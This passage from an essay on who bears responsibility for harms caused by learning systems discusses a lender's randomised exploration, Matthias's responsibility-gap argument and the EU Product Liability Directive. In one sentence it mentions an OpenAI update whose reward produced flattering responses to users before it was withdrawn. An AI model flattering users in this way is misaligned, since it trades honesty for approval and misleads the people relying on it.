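The reply is especially strong for exploration. Suppose the lender already funds group C on most days but sets its program to choose at random on one day in ten. It can't predict which applicants will lose out, but over 1,000 days it can expect about 67 from group C to lose a loan to a riskier applicant. The lender chose that number when it chose the setting. OpenAI likewise couldn't have foreseen each flattering response, but it chose the reward, released the update and was able to withdraw it. It later accepted that it was responsible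 for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

Matthias's argument is stronger when nobody could reasonably have foreseen the kind of harm, such as heart damage that appears ten years after a new dose. It may then be wrong to blame the hospital or the developer. But somebody still has to bear the loss, and a developer who profits from the system has a weaker case than an innocent bystander for leaving it with the patient.

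The EU has taken this approach in its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A patient injured by a defective dosing system could claim under it, but a creditworthy applicant wrongly refused by a lender's program would have to rely on other laws.
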